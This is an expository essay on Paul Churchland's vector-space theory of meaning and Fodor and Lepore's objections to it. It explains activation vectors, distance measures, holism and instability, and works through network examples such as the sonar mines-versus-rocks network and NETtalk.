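# Churchland's Vector-Space Account of Meaning and Fodor and Lepore's Objections

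## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

State-space semantics is a theory of what gives thoughts their meaning, developed by the philosopher Paul Churchland from 1986 onwards. Any account of the mind has to explain what makes two people's concepts alike, given that no two people have exactly the same beliefs or the same brain. Churchland treats the activity of a group of neurons at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and he holds that the point gets its meaning from its position relative to other points. Two people's concepts of a dog are then alike to the extent that they have similar positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, philosophers at Rutgers University, argued through most of the 1990s that the theory cannot work.

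Fodor and Lepore were criticizing a theory of brains and the small artificial networks of the time, but language models also represent words as long lists of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) includes among the sources of meaning holism theories that derive a word's meaning from its distribution in a body of text. Meaning holism is the family of views that Fodor and Lepore set out to refute.

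### Units, vectors and distance

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, each loosely modelled on a neuron. Every connection into a unit has a weight, a number that determines how strongly the incoming signal affects the unit and whether it raises or lowers the unit's activity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, a unit multiplies each incoming signal by its weight, adds up the products, and turns the total into a new activity level, which it then passes on. With signals of 0.6 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −1, the total is 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.0. Units are usually arranged in layers, and the activity of one layer is the input to the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training changes the weights to reduce the network's errors.

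An activation vector lists the activity of every unit in a layer, in a fixed order. Three units with activities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 give the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), and these numbers are also the coordinates of a point. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a brain region in the same way. Each neuron supplies one dimension, and an object that a person looks at corresponds to one point. The arithmetic is the same for a million dimensions as for two, although nobody can picture a million-dimensional space.

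Two measures of closeness come up again and again. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points:

d(a, b) = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …]

For a = (3, 4) and b = (6, 8), that is √(9 + 16) = 5. Cosine similarity ignores how long the vectors are and compares only their directions from the origin:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

For the same pair, the cosine is (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1, the highest possible value, because b points in the same direction as a and is twice as long. A third point, c = (4, 3), is about 1.4 from a and has a cosine of 0.96 with it. So c is closer to a by Euclidean distance, but b is closer by cosine. Calling two activation vectors "similar" therefore means little without a chosen measure. Researchers on language models mostly use cosine. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) used Euclidean distance in *How Can I Know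 What You Think?*, and their experiments on small networks became Churchland's main evidence late in the dispute.

Both formulas need two vectors with the same number of entries in matching order, so the Euclidean distance between (3, 4) and (3, 4, 1) is undefined. Human brains differ in their number of neurons, and no neuron in one brain has a designated counterpart in another, so the formulas do not apply directly to two people. Laakso and Cottrell start from this difficulty and ask, "How do my mental states compare to yours?"

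A neural space, whose axes are neurons or units, differs from what Fodor and Lepore call a semantic space, whose axes stand for properties such as hardness or nose width. A point in a semantic space might describe a face as having a fairly wide nose, whereas a point in a neural space records only how active the neurons or units are. Much of the dispute is about whether Churchland is justified in moving from a neural space to a semantic one.

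### Inferential role and the slope towards holism

Fodor and Lepore's objection to this geometry comes from the philosophy of language. It starts from the thought that a word must have its meaning because of some other fact about it. Something must make "dog" mean dog and not proton. *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991) sorts the candidates into two families. A word might get its meaning from its relation to things in the world, such as dogs causing people to say or think "dog", or from its relations to other words. The standard argument for the second view is that "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus yet seem to differ in meaning, since a person can deny without contradiction that one is the other.

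The most developed theory of the word-to-word kind is inferential role semantics. Block (1993), who defends the theory, defines inferential roles in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*. They belong primarily to sentences, because people infer from and to sentences. A sentence's role is a pair of sets, the inferences that lead to it and the inferences that lead from it. A word's role is the set of roles of all the sentences that contain it.

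Churchland started out close to this view. In a 1979 book, he held that a term gets its meaning from its place in a language's whole network of sentences. His later theory replaces sentences with points, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still classes it as a relative of inferential role semantics, because a point's relations to other points determine which representation it is. Because of this similarity, Fodor and Lepore thought the old objections would apply to it too.

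The dispute begins with the question of how many inferences help determine a word's meaning. Atomists, including Fodor, say that none do, at least for basic concepts, each of which has its meaning independently of the rest. Molecularists say that a few do, so the meaning of "kill" depends on "cause" and "die" but not on anyone's opinions about murderers. Holists say that all of them do, so the meaning of each word depends on the meanings of all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how quickly the links spread with the example of "squirrel", which connects to "animal", then to "koala", then to "Australia", and in a few more steps to any other word.

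Molecularism seems intuitive, but it has to distinguish the inferences that fix meaning from those that merely express beliefs. Philosophers call this the analytic/synthetic distinction. An analytic statement is true because of what its words mean, and a synthetic one is true partly because of how the world is. "Brown cows are animals" looks analytic, while "Brown cows are dangerous", if true, is true because of something about the cows.

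W. V. O. Quine argued in 1951 that nobody had drawn the line between analytic and synthetic statements without already assuming it. The usual definitions of "analytic" appeal to sameness of meaning, and attempts to define sameness of meaning lead back to analyticity. He also held that experience tests beliefs together, not one at a time, so a person faced with an unexpected observation may give up any of them, including apparent definitions. Quine's doubt is less widely shared than it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports growing optimism about a workable distinction, alongside continuing controversy. Fodor and Lepore sided with Quine, as did many of their opponents.

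Bringing back the analytic-synthetic distinction might not rescue molecularism anyway. Block points out that there seem to be too few analytic truths to distinguish one word's meaning from another's. "Cats are grown-up kittens" may be analytic, but "dogs are grown-up puppies" has the same form, and once the particular words are set aside, nothing in such truths separates "cat" from "dog". Truths that everyone counts as synthetic, such as that dogs bark, do separate them.

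Atomism avoids the slope but has a problem of its own. If the concept DOG means dog because dogs cause it, and a fox at dusk also causes it, then the fox ought to be part of what it means. The atomist has to explain why applying DOG to the fox is a mistake and not a correct use of a concept that covers dogs and some foxes. Fodor and others have proposed several explanations, none of which has won general agreement even among atomists. Causal accounts also fit "cat" much better than they fit "unless" or "quickly". So when Fodor and Lepore criticize holism for its problems, they do so from a position that has problems too.

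### The instability objection

Put these ideas together and an argument against holism follows. Block, who calls it the Old Hat, runs it with a snake. Suppose one person infers "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake" and another does not. If every inference counts towards meaning, this one belongs to the meanings of "rattling", "snake" and "dangerous", and the two people differ in what they mean by all three. The sentence "rattling snakes are dangerous", which the first accepts and the second rejects, is then not the same claim in both mouths. They have not disagreed. In general form:

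1. The meaning of a word is its inferential role.
2. No principled line separates the inferences that fix meaning from the rest, so if any count, all do.
3. Any two people differ in some of the inferences they accept.
4. Inferences link words, so a difference in one place spreads to the others.
5. Therefore no two people mean the same by any of their words.

The same reasoning applies to one person at two times. Someone who stops believing that dogs make good pets has not changed her mind, because the sentence she now rejects differs in meaning from the one she used to accept. Learning by inference also becomes puzzling, since a really new conclusion would alter the meanings of the premises. The reasoning causes trouble for psychology too, because a generalisation such as "People who are thirsty and believe there is water in front of them will try to drink it" is useful only if many people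 can have exactly that belief.

The argument assumes that every change in what a person infers changes what she means. Quine's doubt shows at most that everything she infers helps to determine what she means. A student's average, for example, depends on all of her marks but can stay the same when two of them change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point in terms of functions, noting that the holist's critic must assume that different inferential roles always yield different meanings in order to get instability. A theory that identifies meaning with the whole role grants this assumption. So would a version of Churchland's theory that identified a concept with one exact point, since any movement of the point would change the concept. A version that uses regions could allow some movement within a region without a change of concept.

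Most holists would rather not accept instability, but Fodor and Lepore do not regard it as a formal contradiction in holism. In their 1991 paper, they allow that a determined holist could accept it and live with the consequences.

### Why similarity looks like a way out

The most common reply is that sameness of meaning is too strict a requirement. Perhaps no two people mean exactly the same thing by "cat", but their meanings are close enough for conversation, disagreement and psychology. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, fairly describe the proposal as treating similarity of meaning as basic and sameness as its limiting case, which actual speakers may never reach. If this works, Quine's problem becomes much less serious, because nobody has to say which inferences are essential to a meaning. Differences in belief would make only small differences in meaning and do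 little harm.

The proposal needs to explain what makes two meanings similar. The obvious explanation, that two people mean nearly the same by "cat" because they share most of their beliefs about cats, fails. They share the belief that cats are mammals, for example, only if they mean the same by "mammal", and the holist has just denied that they do. People who use the same word may also share few of the relevant beliefs. The beliefs that a stranger associates with the name "Omaha" may have little in common with those of someone who grew up there.

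Some holists appeal to context. Akeel Bilgrami, for instance, argues that only a few beliefs matter in any one conversation. When a host offers sugar with the coffee and a guest accepts it, they need to agree only that sugar is sweet and on a handful of other things, whatever else each believes about sugar. This is plausible for the coffee example but less so for disagreements, where the disputed belief is the one that matters and the two people do not share it.

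Churchland's geometry is appealing because distance comes in degrees, and one can measure it between two activation vectors without first counting shared beliefs. In a 1992 passage that Laakso and Cottrell quote, Fodor and Lepore replied that two concepts occupy similar positions only if they lie in the same space, and that spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same. Churchland's account, they argued, therefore relies on sameness of meaning, which was the original problem.

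### What each side wanted

Churchland's larger aim was to build the theory of mind on neuroscience. In *Representation and high-speed computation in neural networks*, Churchland (1990) argues that if the brain were a general-purpose computer, its wiring would reveal almost nothing about the programs it runs. He thought the brain was a specialised machine, so its wiring would be among the best evidence of how it computes. He hypothesised that the brain represents a state of affairs by a position in a state space and computes by transforming positions in one space into positions in another. His examples included tastes and faces. He hoped to replace a conception of thinking modelled on sentences and logic with a "geometrical" one.

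That hope went with a more drastic view, eliminative materialism, which holds that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a false theory that neuroscience will one day replace. This makes Churchland's position on meaning unclear. Fodor and Lepore complain in a footnote that he seems unable to decide whether similarity of content is real or there is no such thing as meaning, and say they are arguing only against the Churchland who thinks it is real. Their complaint is partly fair, because a thorough eliminativist has no need to explain how two people can share a belief, whereas someone who proposes a theory of conceptual similarity must offer at least a substitute for that explanation.

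Fodor had long defended the view Churchland wanted to replace, that thinking is computation over sentence-like symbols in the head. He and Lepore wanted contents that different people can share and that can combine. They define a language as compositional if the meaning of a complex expression depends only on its grammatical structure and the meanings of its parts, and they call the compositionality of natural languages "non-negotiable". Without it, they argue, it would be baffling that speakers can express an open-ended range of thoughts, and that any language able to express the thought that John loves Mary can also express the thought that Mary loves John. Inferential roles do not seem to combine in this way. Someone may infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" without inferring it from "brown" or from "cow". For Fodor and Lepore, then, a theory that made concepts comparable between people would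 still fail if those concepts could not combine into thoughts.

The exchange itself ran for thirteen years. Fodor and Lepore list most of it in a note to their last contribution.

- 1986: Churchland publishes "Some Reductive Strategies in Cognitive Neurobiology" in the journal *Mind*.
- 1992: Fodor and Lepore attack the theory in their book *Holism: A Shopper's Guide*, in the chapter "State Space Semantics (and A Brief Conclusion): Paul Churchland".
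- 1993: Churchland answers in *State-space semantics and meaning holism*, in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, and Fodor and Lepore reply in the same volume.
- 1996: Robert McCauley's collection *The Churchlands and Their Critics* contains a chapter and a reply by Fodor and Lepore, along with two answers from Churchland, including a "Second Reply to Fodor and Lepore".
- 1998: Churchland publishes "Conceptual Similarity across Sensory and Neural Diversity: The Fodor/Lepore Challenge Answered" in the *Journal of Philosophy*, relying on Laakso and Cottrell's measurements.
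- 1999: Fodor and Lepore respond in the same journal with "All at Sea in Semantic Space".

Both sides claimed to have won. In *Empiricism and State Space Semantics* (2005), Jesse Prinz thought both claims were premature because Churchland had answered some of the objections but not others. He also argued that an extreme empiricism about concepts, which Fodor and Lepore had mentioned as a possible solution only to dismiss it, was more workable than either side believed.

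## How Churchland turns activation patterns into meanings

Churchland based his theory on the senses and the control of movement, and its core is already in *Some Reductive Strategies in Cognitive Neurobiology* (1986). A stimulus, such as a mouthful of food, produces an activation vector in one group of neurons, and nearby vectors represent similar things. Connections to the next group convert the vector into a point in a second space, and further connections convert that point in turn, until the activity reaches the muscles. Churchland's later books, *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989) and *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995), add artificial networks that learn from examples. These networks suggest how a space without categories can acquire them.

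### Tastes, smells and faces

Taste is the simplest case. Churchland took the human tongue to have four kinds of receptor, for sweet, sour, salty and bitter, each with its own pathway to the brain. A sweet taste is a high level of activity in one pathway and a low level in the other three. Neuroscientists already called this the across-fibre pattern theory of taste. If a person can distinguish only ten levels of activity in each pathway, the four-dimensional space still has 10,000 distinguishable points.

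For smell, Churchland assumed six types of receptor with ten levels each, which gives 10⁶ odours. He credited dogs with seven types and thirty levels, which gives 30⁷, or about 22 billion. He therefore no longer found it mysterious that a dog could pick out any one person from a world population he put at 3.5 billion. His biology is out of date, since researchers now recognise a fifth basic taste, umami, and about 400 types of human smell receptor. But the extra dimensions help his argument, because each one multiplies the number of points. Churchland's totals are upper limits. They assume that every combination of levels can occur and that an animal can notice a one-level change on any axis, whatever the levels on the others.

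A small example with invented numbers shows how the theory gets from points to similarity. Suppose that three foods produce these levels of activity, on a scale from 0 to 9:

| | Sweet | Sour | Salty | Bitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Peach | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Olive | 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The Euclidean distances are:

- honey to peach: √(1² + 2² + 0² + 1²) = √6 ≈ 2.4
- honey to olive: √(7² + 0² + 8² + 3²) = √122 ≈ 11.0
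- peach to olive: √(6² + 2² + 8² + 4²) = √120 ≈ 11.0

So honey should taste much more like peach than like olive, and honey and peach should seem about equally unlike olive. We can test this by asking people to rate how similar the tastes are. But the prediction depends on how we measure distance. Honey diluted until every pathway is half as active would be at (4, 1, 0, 1), which is 4.2 from undiluted honey and further away than peach. By cosine similarity, though, diluted honey matches undiluted honey perfectly, and peach does not. We can only find out which measure suits taste from people's judgements.

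Psychologists were measuring meaning by distance before Churchland. In 1957 Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum published *The Measurement of Meaning*. They asked people to rate words on seven-point scales between opposites such as good and bad or strong and weak. Each word's ratings formed a list of numbers, and they used the Euclidean formula to calculate the distance between two words. They found that three dimensions, which they called evaluation, potency and activity, accounted for much of the variation. The axes of this "semantic space" had meanings from the start because the raters understood the adjectives, but Churchland's axes are the activation levels of neurons, which have no such labels.

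In Churchland's 1986 examples, the axes of the taste space are nerve pathways, while those of the face space stand for features such as the length of the nose or the width of the face. He suggested that the face space might have perhaps twenty dimensions. With only five levels on each, that makes 5²⁰ points, or about 95 trillion. On this account, photographs of Einstein as a young and an old man look alike because they occupy nearby positions in the viewer's face space. The faces of close relatives should also be near one another.

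A representation can be a path as well as a point. The angles of a cat's hip, knee and ankle define a three-dimensional space in which each posture of the hind leg is a point. A galloping stride is a closed loop in this space, and the cat can control the stride by keeping its leg's posture on that loop.

### From seeing to reaching

An animal also has to act on what it senses. Churchland's example is an imaginary crab with two swivelling eyes and one jointed arm. When both eyes point at a piece of food, their two angles determine where the food is and form a point in a two-dimensional sensory space. The shoulder and elbow angles that would bring the tip of the arm to the food form a point in a two-dimensional motor space. To reach what it sees, the crab needs a function that maps each sensory point to a suitable motor point.

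Churchland places the eyes four units to either side of the arm's base and makes each half of the arm seven units long. If the left eye is at 60° and the right eye at 120°, measured from the same horizontal direction, their lines of sight meet straight ahead of the crab at a distance of 4 × tan 60°, or about 6.9 units. Shoulder, elbow and food form a triangle with sides of 7, 7 and 6.9. This triangle is almost equilateral, so the upper arm points about 30° above the horizontal and the elbow bends by about 121°. The function therefore takes (60°, 120°) to roughly (30°, 121°).

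If the food comes closer, so that the eyes turn to (50°, 130°), the arm must go to about (20°, 140°). If it moves away and the eyes turn to (70°, 110°), the arm must go to about (52°, 77°). Each eye movement covers 14 units in the sensory space, but the corresponding arm movements cover about 22 and 49 units in the motor space. Churchland illustrates this with a picture of the whole sensory grid projected into the motor space, where neighbouring points remain neighbours but the distances between them stretch or shrink. This complicates a theory that explains similarity by distance, because two states can be close in one layer of a brain and much farther apart in the next.

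A crab cannot do trigonometry, so Churchland proposed that the layout of two sheets of nerve fibres replaces the calculation, a mechanism he called a state-space sandwich. The upper sheet represents the eye angles as a grid, and the lower one represents the arm angles. The upper grid is distorted so that each crossing lies directly above the appropriate crossing in the lower grid. Short vertical fibres carry the signal down, firing only when both fibres at an upper crossing are active.

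Churchland's best biological example was the superior colliculus, a layered structure in the midbrain that helps turn the eyes towards a sudden movement. Its top layer maps the retina, and its deepest layer maps eye movements. When researchers stimulate a point in the deepest layer with an electrode, the eyes jump towards the part of the scene that the cells directly above it respond to. Churchland suspected that the cerebral cortex works in a similar way, but he admitted that he could not name one cortical area where anyone knew this to be true.

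Two flat sheets can handle only two dimensions at a time. For larger spaces, Churchland turned to a model of the cerebellum by Andras Pellionisz and Rodolfo Llinás, in which many parallel fibres cross the branches of many output cells. For example, four input fibres and three output cells have twelve connections, each with its own strength. Each cell computes a weighted sum of the inputs, as the units of an artificial network do, and the three sums form a new vector. This is multiplication of the input vector by a matrix of connection strengths.

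In the taste example, a cell might have weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 for sweet, sour, salty and bitter. Honey then gives it a total of 8 − 2 + 0 − 2 = 4, peach gives 7 − 4 + 0 − 1 = 2, and olive gives 1 − 2 + 8 − 5 = 2. Peach and olive were 11 apart in the taste space, but this cell responds to them identically. Another cell with different weights could distinguish them. The weights determine which differences carry over to the next space, and a good set of weights preserves the differences the animal needs.

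### How training divides a space

In 1986 Churchland could not say how a brain arrives at good weights. He noted that the cerebellum has a second set of inputs, called climbing fibres, that might adjust the weights. He also pointed to back-propagation, a learning procedure that David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams had just described for artificial networks. Back-propagation became central to his later account.

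Training starts from small random weights. The network receives an example, and the training procedure compares the network's output with the correct answer. If the correct output is (1, 0) and the actual output is (0.6, 0.3), the squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. The procedure works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and changes the weight accordingly. Hidden units have no correct answers of their own, so back-propagation assigns each of them a share of the output error according to the strength of its connections to the output units.

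Categories and regions arise from how output units work, though nothing in this procedure specifies them. An output unit switches from low to high as its total input passes a threshold, which divides the hidden space in two along a flat boundary. If the task is to tell mines from rocks, the output can be right only when the hidden vectors for mines fall on one side of the boundary and those for rocks fall on the other. Training moves the boundary, and it also moves the hidden vectors by changing the weights into the hidden layer. In a network without a hidden layer, training can move only the boundary, because the inputs are fixed.

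One of Churchland's favourite examples is a network that R. Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained in the 1980s to distinguish the sonar echoes of mines from those of rocks. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, the description of their data in a collection maintained by Scott Fahlman, lists 111 echoes from a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, and 97 from a rock of similar shape. Each echo consists of 60 numbers, each giving the energy in one frequency band. Each version of the network had 60 input units, up to 24 hidden units and two output units, one for each kind of object. Gorman and Sejnowski ran through the training echoes 300 times, then tested the network on echoes left out of training.

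When both sets of echoes covered the full range of angles, a network without hidden units classified 73.1 per cent of the test echoes correctly. Twelve hidden units raised this to 90.4 per cent, and 24 did no better. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new echo the label of the most similar stored echo, scored 82.7 per cent. So distance in the original 60-dimensional space already predicted the kind of object fairly well, and the hidden layer rearranged the echoes in a way that made them easier to classify. Three trained people scored between 88 and 97 per cent, though they may have heard details missing from the 60 numbers.

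Churchland describes the hidden space of the trained network as having one region for mines and another for rocks, with a prototype near the centre of each. A clear echo from a mine produces a vector close to the mine prototype, and an ambiguous echo produces one near the boundary. A prototype can be calculated as an average. If three rock echoes produce the vectors (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.2) in a network with two hidden units, the prototype is (0.8, 0.2), even though no echo produced that vector. McCauley (1993) notes in *Brainwork*, his review of *A Neurocomputational Perspective*, that Churchland took the term "prototype" from psychologists' research on concepts, which had found that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. For instance, they treat a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin.

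Error correction does not guarantee tidy regions of this kind, because it trains a network to put each echo on the correct side of the boundary, whether or not the echo is close to a centre. Echoes from the end of a cylinder may also differ greatly from echoes from its side. Gorman and Sejnowski's earlier experiments divided the echoes at random, and some divisions gave poor results, presumably because the training echoes had missed certain angles. Mine echoes might therefore occupy several separate patches of the hidden space, with their average in the empty area between them. Each network has to be checked to see whether a category has a useful prototype.

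### Vowels, consonants and faces

Churchland found a richer set of categories in NETtalk. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained this network to convert written English into speech sounds, as they describe in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). It takes in seven letters at a time and produces the sound of the middle one, using the other six as context. It has 203 input units (29 for each letter position), 80 hidden units, 26 output units, and 18,629 adjustable weights.

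Most of the output units stand for features of pronunciation, such as whether the lips are involved or whether the vocal cords vibrate, and none stands for a whole sound. Similar sounds therefore have similar output vectors. The researchers took the network's answer to be the sound whose vector made the smallest angle with the output vector. Choosing by Euclidean distance worked slightly better.

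After 50 passes through about a thousand words of a child's speech, NETtalk got 95 per cent of the sounds right. Without more training, it got 78 per cent right on a further passage from the same child, so it had learned more than a list of words. To study the hidden layer, the researchers used a network they had trained to 95 per cent accuracy on the thousand most common English words. They listed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". They averaged the hidden vectors over every occurrence of each pairing, which gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space, and then grouped the points by Euclidean distance.

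The largest division completely separated vowels from consonants. Within the vowels, pairings with the same letter tended to fall together, while consonants clustered more by sound. Nobody had programmed this hierarchy into the hidden layer, and Churchland saw it as a system of concepts that the network had developed for its task. However, the trainers had chosen output features that describe vowels and consonants in different terms, so any network that produces those features correctly has to treat the two groups differently. The 79 points are also averages that the researchers calculated and the network itself never computes.

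Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and they could not match individual hidden units across networks, but the hierarchies were the same apart from some details. This result was important to Churchland because people also have different brains and learn from different experiences. McCauley quotes him as saying that people react to the world similarly "because their activation spaces are similarly partitioned", whatever the differences between their synapses.

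McCauley also finds a tension here. Elsewhere in the same book, Churchland argues that the weights are more fundamental, because two networks with the same partitions can respond differently to further training. Predicting how a person's concepts would change would therefore require knowing the weights. Churchland can hold both views if partitions explain what people currently have in common and weights explain how they will learn. But then concepts belong with the partitions, and facts about the weights are not part of what anyone means.

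An experiment on NETtalk is relevant to the instability objection. Sejnowski and Rosenberg changed every weight in a trained network by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, where the average size of a weight was 0.8. This had little effect on performance. The changes must have moved the hidden vectors, so the vectors can move a good deal before the network's answers change, as we would expect if concepts are regions of activation space.

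The third network, built by Garrison Cottrell and his colleagues, recognizes faces. Churchland made it a central example in *The Engine of Reason*. Its input is a photograph of 64 by 64 dots, so the input layer has 4,096 units. Eighty hidden units connect to eight output units, which indicate whether the picture shows a face, whether the face is male or female, and whose it is. The training set had 64 photographs of 11 people and 13 pictures of other things. After training, the network could identify nearly all new photographs of the same people. With strangers, it could still tell faces from other pictures, and it got the sex right about four times in five.

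Churchland describes the hidden space as a set of nested regions. Faces occupy one region and other pictures another. The face region divides into male and female parts, each with its own prototype and smaller regions for individual people. A face of uncertain sex lands near the boundary between the two parts. The axes of this space were quite different from those he had imagined in 1986. Each hidden unit responded most strongly to a blurred pattern, somewhat like a face, that covered the entire image, and none measured the length of a nose.

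In *The View from Vector Space*, Stein (2014) extends this account to the reading of emotions, which he treats as a further stage of processing after a face has been recognised. He also mentions the painter Arcimboldo, whose arrangements of fruit and vegetables look like portraits. These arrangements presumably produce activation vectors in the face region, although the viewer is not looking at a face. On Churchland's theory, the viewer's state represents a face because of its position in the vector space, so it misrepresents the vegetables. But a critic could ask why the region should stand only for faces, which is the same problem the atomist has with the fox at dusk. A brain has nothing like the trainers' labels that determine which answers count as correct in Cottrell's network.

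### Information, similarity and meaning

Churchland concludes from these examples that activation vectors carry information about the world, that distances between them match the similarities people perceive, and that a vector's position gives it its meaning. He tends to treat these three claims as one, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The sonar network's hidden vectors do carry information about the object, since anyone who could read them could tell mines from rocks most of the time. But carrying information is not enough for meaning. The network computes each hidden vector from the 60 numbers of the echo, so the vector cannot contain any information about the object that the echo lacks. If carrying information about a mine were enough to mean *mine*, the echo would mean *mine* before it reached the network. Training arranges the information in a useful way,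 which is why Churchland needs the geometry of the vectors to account for meaning.

Whether distance matches perceived similarity is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between senses. Churchland thought that experiments already supported the match for taste. McCauley reports that Churchland goes further for colour, identifying what it is like to see red with a pattern of activity at a certain place in the brain's colour space. In support, McCauley notes that two colours that look closer to each other than to a third are also closer in that space. Artificial networks perceive nothing, so they need a substitute for perceived similarity, such as the mistakes they make. NETtalk often confused the "th" in "thesis" with the "th" in "these", which differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate. Here again the choice of output features made such confusions more likely.

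Even a perfect match between distance and similarity would not show that a vector gets its meaning from its position. In a well-organised library, books on similar subjects stand close together, so a visitor can learn a lot about an unfamiliar book from its neighbours. But moving a book on beetles to the history section would not make it a history book. Activation vectors might likewise get their meanings in some other way, for instance from what causes them, and those with similar meanings might be close together because that order is useful to the brain.

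Churchland's best answer is that a book contains words, whereas an activation vector is only a list of activity levels. Without its relations to other vectors, to the senses and to behaviour, nothing about the vector could make it represent one thing rather than another. This is reasonable, but it leaves open which of those relations determine meaning. Fodor could accept that a vector has no meaning in isolation and say that it gets its meaning from its causes in the world. Stein attributes to Churchland the view that mental states are activation patterns, but this does not settle the question either, because a belief could be a pattern of neural activity and still get its content from something outside the brain.

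The examples are also very different from the thoughts people express in sentences. NETtalk pronounces words but neither represents them as words nor understands them. In 1986 Churchland suggested that grammatical sentences might all lie on one surface in some very large space, with the logical relations between them appearing as spatial relations. He added, "I do not know how to do this, of course." He also wondered whether the brain stores separate beliefs at all, or whether a belief is more like one view of a hologram, which contains no separate pictures but shows a different image from each angle.

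"Position," too, can mean either a vector's exact coordinates or its place relative to the other vectors in the space. The three NETtalk networks had completely different weights, and no hidden unit in one had a counterpart in another, so they could not have shared coordinates. If they had anything like a common concept of a vowel, it lay in how their points were grouped. Churchland therefore needs the relative sense, in which two networks share a concept only as far as their groupings agree. All three NETtalk networks separated vowels from consonants, but they differed in some of the finer divisions.

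## Fodor and Lepore's question about what the dimensions mean

Whether two points are close depends on what the axes of their space measure. Fodor and Lepore make this point with a picture from *The Engine of Reason* in which Churchland plots faces on three axes, one of them the width of the nose. They ask what would happen if that axis stood for the weight of the face's owner instead. Suppose that three people have these scores, on an invented scale:

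| | Nose width | Eye spacing | Owner's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 |

With nose width and eye spacing as the axes, A is at (1, 1), B at (1, 2) and C at (4, 1):

- A to B: √(0² + 1²) = 1
- A to C: √(3² + 0²) = 3

So B is the closer match to A. With weight in place of nose width, A stays at (1, 1), but B moves to (5, 2) and C to (2, 1):

- A to B: √(4² + 1²) = √17 ≈ 4.1
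- A to C: √(1² + 0²) = 1

C is now closer to A than B is, although the faces haven't changed. The choice of units matters too. If we return to nose width and eye spacing but measure eye spacing in units a fifth of the size, the points become (1, 5), (1, 10) and (4, 5). A is then 5 from B and 3 from C.

For faces, Churchland can reply that the evidence rules out the weight space, because distances in it would be bad at predicting which faces people find alike. Fodor and Lepore agree that he is making an empirical claim, that distance along the right dimensions should predict perceived similarity. But although a psychologist could use good predictions to choose the axes, they would not explain why a position on one of those axes represents a nose as wide. Outside perception, there may also be no single similarity judgement to predict. Things are always similar in some respect, and in Churchland's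 theory the axes specify the respects. People may group a whale with a shark when thinking about where animals live, and with a cow when thinking about how animals breathe.

### The argument in steps

Fodor and Lepore build two questions on this, one about how to choose the dimensions and one about where the dimensions get their own meaning. Together they make an argument against the theory:

1. According to Churchland, two concepts are similar in content if they have similar positions in a space.
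2. The same concepts have different positions in spaces with different dimensions, so something must make one choice of dimensions correct.
3. A position gives a concept content only if the dimensions have content. A high value on some axis makes APPLE partly about redness only if the axis stands for redness.
4. A dimension cannot get its content from the concepts located on it, because they get theirs from the dimension.
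5. It cannot get its content from its position in a second space either, because the dimensions of that space would need content too.
6. So dimensions must get their content from something other than position, and Churchland has not said what.
7. Therefore position in a space does not explain similarity of content.

Churchland later rejected the third step. His early examples do not support this rejection, because he labelled the axes of the face space with features such as nose length.

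### Choosing the dimensions

Apples are typically red, so a theorist might place APPLE in a space of colours, with a high value for redness. But a typical red is the colour of an apple, so she could just as well place RED in a space of fruits, with a high value for apple. Both arrangements record the same association, and Fodor and Lepore ask what, if anything, makes the first one right. Definitions raise the same difficulty, since one can define a mother as a female parent or a parent as a mother or father.

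Fodor and Lepore deliberately compare Churchland's theory with older theories that defined a concept by a set of semantic features, each either present or absent. On the two features *male* and *adult*, MAN is (1, 1), BOY is (1, 0), WOMAN is (0, 1) and GIRL is (0, 0). MAN is therefore at a distance of 1 from BOY and about 1.4 from GIRL. Fodor and Lepore point out that such a feature theory is just a vector space with two values on each axis. Like Churchland's theory, it measures how similar MAN is to BOY, but it doesn't explain what its dimensions, here *male* and *adult*, mean or how they are related.

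Each concept that a theorist turns into a dimension is therefore one more concept whose meaning the space does not explain. In the limiting case, every concept is its own dimension. DOG is then (1, 0, 0), WOLF is (0, 1, 0) and PROTON is (0, 0, 1). Each is √2 from the other two, so DOG is no closer to WOLF than to PROTON. The theory is reduced to the claim that "dog" means dog, which is true but explains nothing. Fodor and Lepore conclude that analyzing concepts into dimensions is trivial unless something limits what can be a dimension.

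The obvious way to limit the dimensions is to allow only those that matter to the concept. Ramalho's *Paul Churchland e a Problemática da Semântica dos Estados Mentais* (2010) traces this part of the objection to Fodor and Lepore's 1992 book. A space that contains DOG presumably needs a dimension for being an animal but not one for having a wet nose, and Churchland has to justify treating them differently. If his reason is that being an animal is part of the meaning of "dog" and having a wet nose is not, he has brought back the analytic/synthetic distinction, which he wanted to do without. If he includes every dimension, all of a person's beliefs about dogs affect the position of DOG, and he faces the instability objection again.

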